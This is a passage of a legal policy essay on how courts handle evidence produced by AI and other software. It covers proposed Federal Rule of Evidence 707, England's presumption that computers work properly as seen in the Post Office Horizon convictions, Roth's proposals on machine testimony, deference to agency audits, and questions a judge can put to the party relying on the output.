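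More than 70 written comments followed, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause*. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* explains that the group endorsed the rule because AI outputs often function like expert testimony. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

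Others saw no need for the rule. A witness whose statement appears in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) had searched the case law and found no attempt to offer a generative AI program's conclusions without an expert. This is weak evidence that AI output isn't offered that way, because the finding doesn't cover other kinds of AI, such as face recognition, and judges rarely write opinions about admitting printouts that nobody objects to. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

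The American Association for Justice complained that the rule was too broad and could make it harder to use ordinary evidence such as location data and surveillance video. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the wording would probably encourage unreliable evidence. That could happen if lawyers read a rule about AI evidence offered without an expert as permission to leave the expert out.

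The committee redrafted the rule in response. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated, requires reasonable notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof. The accompanying draft note suggests convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

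Some commenters wanted to require an expert in every case. The committee was right to allow for test results, since an expert who can explain a program fluently but has never tested it can tell the jury little about how often the program is wrong. But unlike a printed study, an expert can answer questions about whether the tests resemble the case.

Under the draft note, judges would usually consider whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances, whether people independent of the developer had evaluated it, and what records it keeps and deletes. The records factor would give a police department a reason to turn on draft retention. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless an expert can show how the system was trained and that its error rate is low.

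On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to publish the new version until it had consulted technology experts. They met in Boston on October 15. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), the panelists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, and the committee appeared split. In November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

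For now, judges have to use the existing rules, which let them insist on an expert or exclude an output under Rule 403 if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Bellin would extend the ban on hearsay, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, to cover AI output. Furman's committee thought hearsay law a poor fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. But courts often exclude a person's statement precisely because nobody can question him, so this objection isn't decisive. It would be harder to decide which AI output to admit, because some hearsay exceptions assume that people rarely lie when startled or dying, and that assumption doesn't apply to software.

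Rule 707 would also have done little for Arteaga. It applies to AI evidence that a party offers at trial, and a prosecutor could leave that evidence out and call only the two witnesses. The federal evidence rules, apart from those on privilege, also don't govern warrant applications. Defendants therefore need disclosure rules as well. Ontario may go further in civil cases. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes a proposal, awaiting the provincial attorney general's approval, that would require parties to disclose which AI system they used, how its developer trained it and what prompts they gave it.

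### England's presumption and the Post Office

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require the party relying on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that section in 1999 on the recommendation of the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, and the older common-law presumption applied again.

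In the same period, the Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Horizon did not use AI. When it showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office often brought charges of theft or false accounting against the subpostmaster who ran the branch. Hundreds of subpostmasters were wrongly convicted because of faults in the system, as SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) recounts.

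The presumption left a subpostmaster to find evidence that Horizon had gone wrong, while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of its faults. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, had asked repeatedly for more data before a jury convicted her in 2010 of stealing about £74,000. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in April 2021. The presumption was only part of the cause, because the Post Office also failed in its duty to disclose the faults it knew about. But a defendant may never get the records she needs to show a fault if she must produce evidence of one before anyone takes her request seriously.

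The Court of Appeal asked whether there was any independent evidence of an actual loss, rather than just a shortage in Horizon's figures. A customer's receipt for a deposit that never reached the bank would have been independent evidence, but a count of the cash in the safe was not, because investigators compared the total with the amount Horizon calculated should be there.

Even software that is nearly always right can be wrong in most of the cases that reach a court. Suppose 12,000 branches each produce a set of accounts every month, or 144,000 sets a year. The software shows a false shortfall in 1 set in 1,000, and theft by the subpostmaster causes a real one in 1 set in 2,000. Each year there would be 144 false shortfalls and 72 real ones. A court that presumed the software was working correctly would be wrong about two-thirds of the shortfalls, even though the software was right about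 99.9% of the accounts.

The presumption fits AI even less well. A face search can work as designed and still return an innocent lookalike, so proof that it worked properly does not show that it found the right person. Researchers from Probable Futures, a project at Northumbria University, told the government that both section 69 and the presumption are outdated for systems whose outputs are probabilities.

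The Ministry of Justice's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), opened in January 2025 and has closed. *Computers not flawless, says Law Society* (New Law Journal, 2025) reports that the Law Society asked for a clear definition of computer evidence, regular reviews and disclosure. A later article, *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* (Solicitors Journal), calls for urgent reform and cites reports that the courts service covered up a software bug that had caused evidence to disappear. The government that issued the call left office in 2026, and the legal presumption that computers work correctly does not appear to have changed.

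A reform limited to AI might not cover software like Horizon, which caused the best-known failure of computer evidence. The redrafted Rule 707, whose narrower wording satisfied the rule's critics, defines AI as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions". Software that adds up a branch's accounts, as Horizon did, arguably does none of these.

### Andrea Roth's proposals

Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, proposed a broader approach in *Machine Testimony* (2017). She argues that when a party asks a jury to believe a machine's claim, the machine's credibility is at issue, much as a witness's would be. Oaths and cross-examination cannot test that credibility, so courts need other methods.

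She proposes standards for designing and operating the machines, which would apply before any case exists. Before trial, the opponent would get access to the machine to try different inputs, along with its earlier outputs on the same matter, just as defendants in federal court can get a prosecution witness's earlier statements. Judges would test reliability before admitting the output, and lawyers could challenge it at trial by pointing out inconsistencies or questioning the people who built and ran the machine. She also considers warning jurors and, for some machines, requiring corroboration.

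Trying different inputs is probably the most useful of these. A programmer can testify about what he meant the software to do, but he seldom knows whether it worked that way in a particular case. In the California drug case, lowering one threshold greatly changed STRmix's result, and questioning would not have shown this as clearly. With a language model, the opponent would have to run each version of the input many times, because the answers also vary by chance.

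Roth's corroboration requirement, like Fan's, should specify that the corroborating evidence must be something the AI output could not have influenced. Some of her other ideas resemble parts of the redrafted Rule 707's note, which mentions research licenses for outside testers, challenges based on inconsistent outputs, and a warning to jurors that machines make mistakes.

### Deferring to an agency's audit

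Most decisions about benefits and licenses never reach a jury. A judge may review them, often with some deference to the agency's expertise. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes "deference to audit" for agencies that use AI, meaning that judges would instead check that the agency has audited the system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. The agency would also keep a file on each system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. Some updates would count as changes to the rule the system applies, and so would require new procedures.

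An audit is much better evidence than an explanation that the agency writes after someone sues. American courts refuse to uphold a decision on reasons that an agency's lawyers think of later, and a language model can supply a fluent reason for almost any result. Even an honest explanation may not show whether a decision was right. Michigan could have explained accurately how MiDAS reached its fraud findings without revealing that most of them would not hold up.

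Caputo points out that an agency can reuse one evaluation across many decisions, so oversight need not cost more with each new case. But his proposal is limited because an overall error rate doesn't show which findings are wrong. Suppose a careful audit finds that 3% of a program's fraud findings are wrong, and the agency makes 1,000 such findings a year. If judges deferred to the audit in every case, about 30 honest claimants would lose each year. This validation can justify using the program to choose which claims to investigate, but the agency should still have to prove fraud with the claimant's own records.

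Judges would also have to examine the standard before deferring to it, because an agency may choose a poor one, as New York did in its gunshot-detection contract.

### Trade secrets, cost and access to experts

Vendors often refuse to reveal how their software works. Some have spent years developing it, as National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) points out, and a competitor could copy what they disclose. A protective order like the one in *Pickett* can address most of this concern. Much of what a defendant needs isn't secret, since the picture the police submitted and the list they got back reveal almost nothing about the algorithm. If a vendor still refuses to allow a fair test, the party that chose its product should not be allowed to use the output, because the opponent had no say in the purchase.

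The cost of experts is harder to deal with. An expert charging $350 an hour for 40 hours costs $14,000, which makes no sense for a claimant disputing a $2,500 overpayment. Critics of Rule 707 worried that it would favor parties who can afford experts. The rule could do so if, for example, a tenant needed an expert to use an AI estimate of her damages. But without such a rule, the same tenant would have to hire an expert to challenge her landlord's AI estimate. Making the party who wants to use the output pay for the expert is generally fairer, though a judge could accept published test results instead when little money is at stake.

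Courts and public defenders could also share the work. If 100 defendants each spent $14,000 testing the same face recognition software, they would spend $1.4 million, mostly on repeating the same tests. A public laboratory could test it once on blurred, badly lit pictures for much less and publish the results. Federal judges can appoint their own experts under Rule 706, which would help a defendant who has none. Each lawyer would still have to check how the police used the software in her client's case.

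### Questions for the party relying on the output

A judge doesn't need to understand the software to ask these questions:

1. Where did you use AI in this case, including to find a suspect or choose whom to investigate, and when did you tell the other side?
2. What exactly did you put into the system, and did anyone edit it first?
3. May I see everything it returned, including the results you rejected?
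4. How often is it wrong on inputs like this one? Who measured that, and how did they know the right answers?
5. Has the vendor changed the system since those tests?
6. Can the other side run it again with different inputs? If not, who is preventing that?
7. Which of your other evidence would look the same if the output were wrong?
8. What did you find that points the other way?
9. If I exclude the output and everything that depends on it, what is left of your case?
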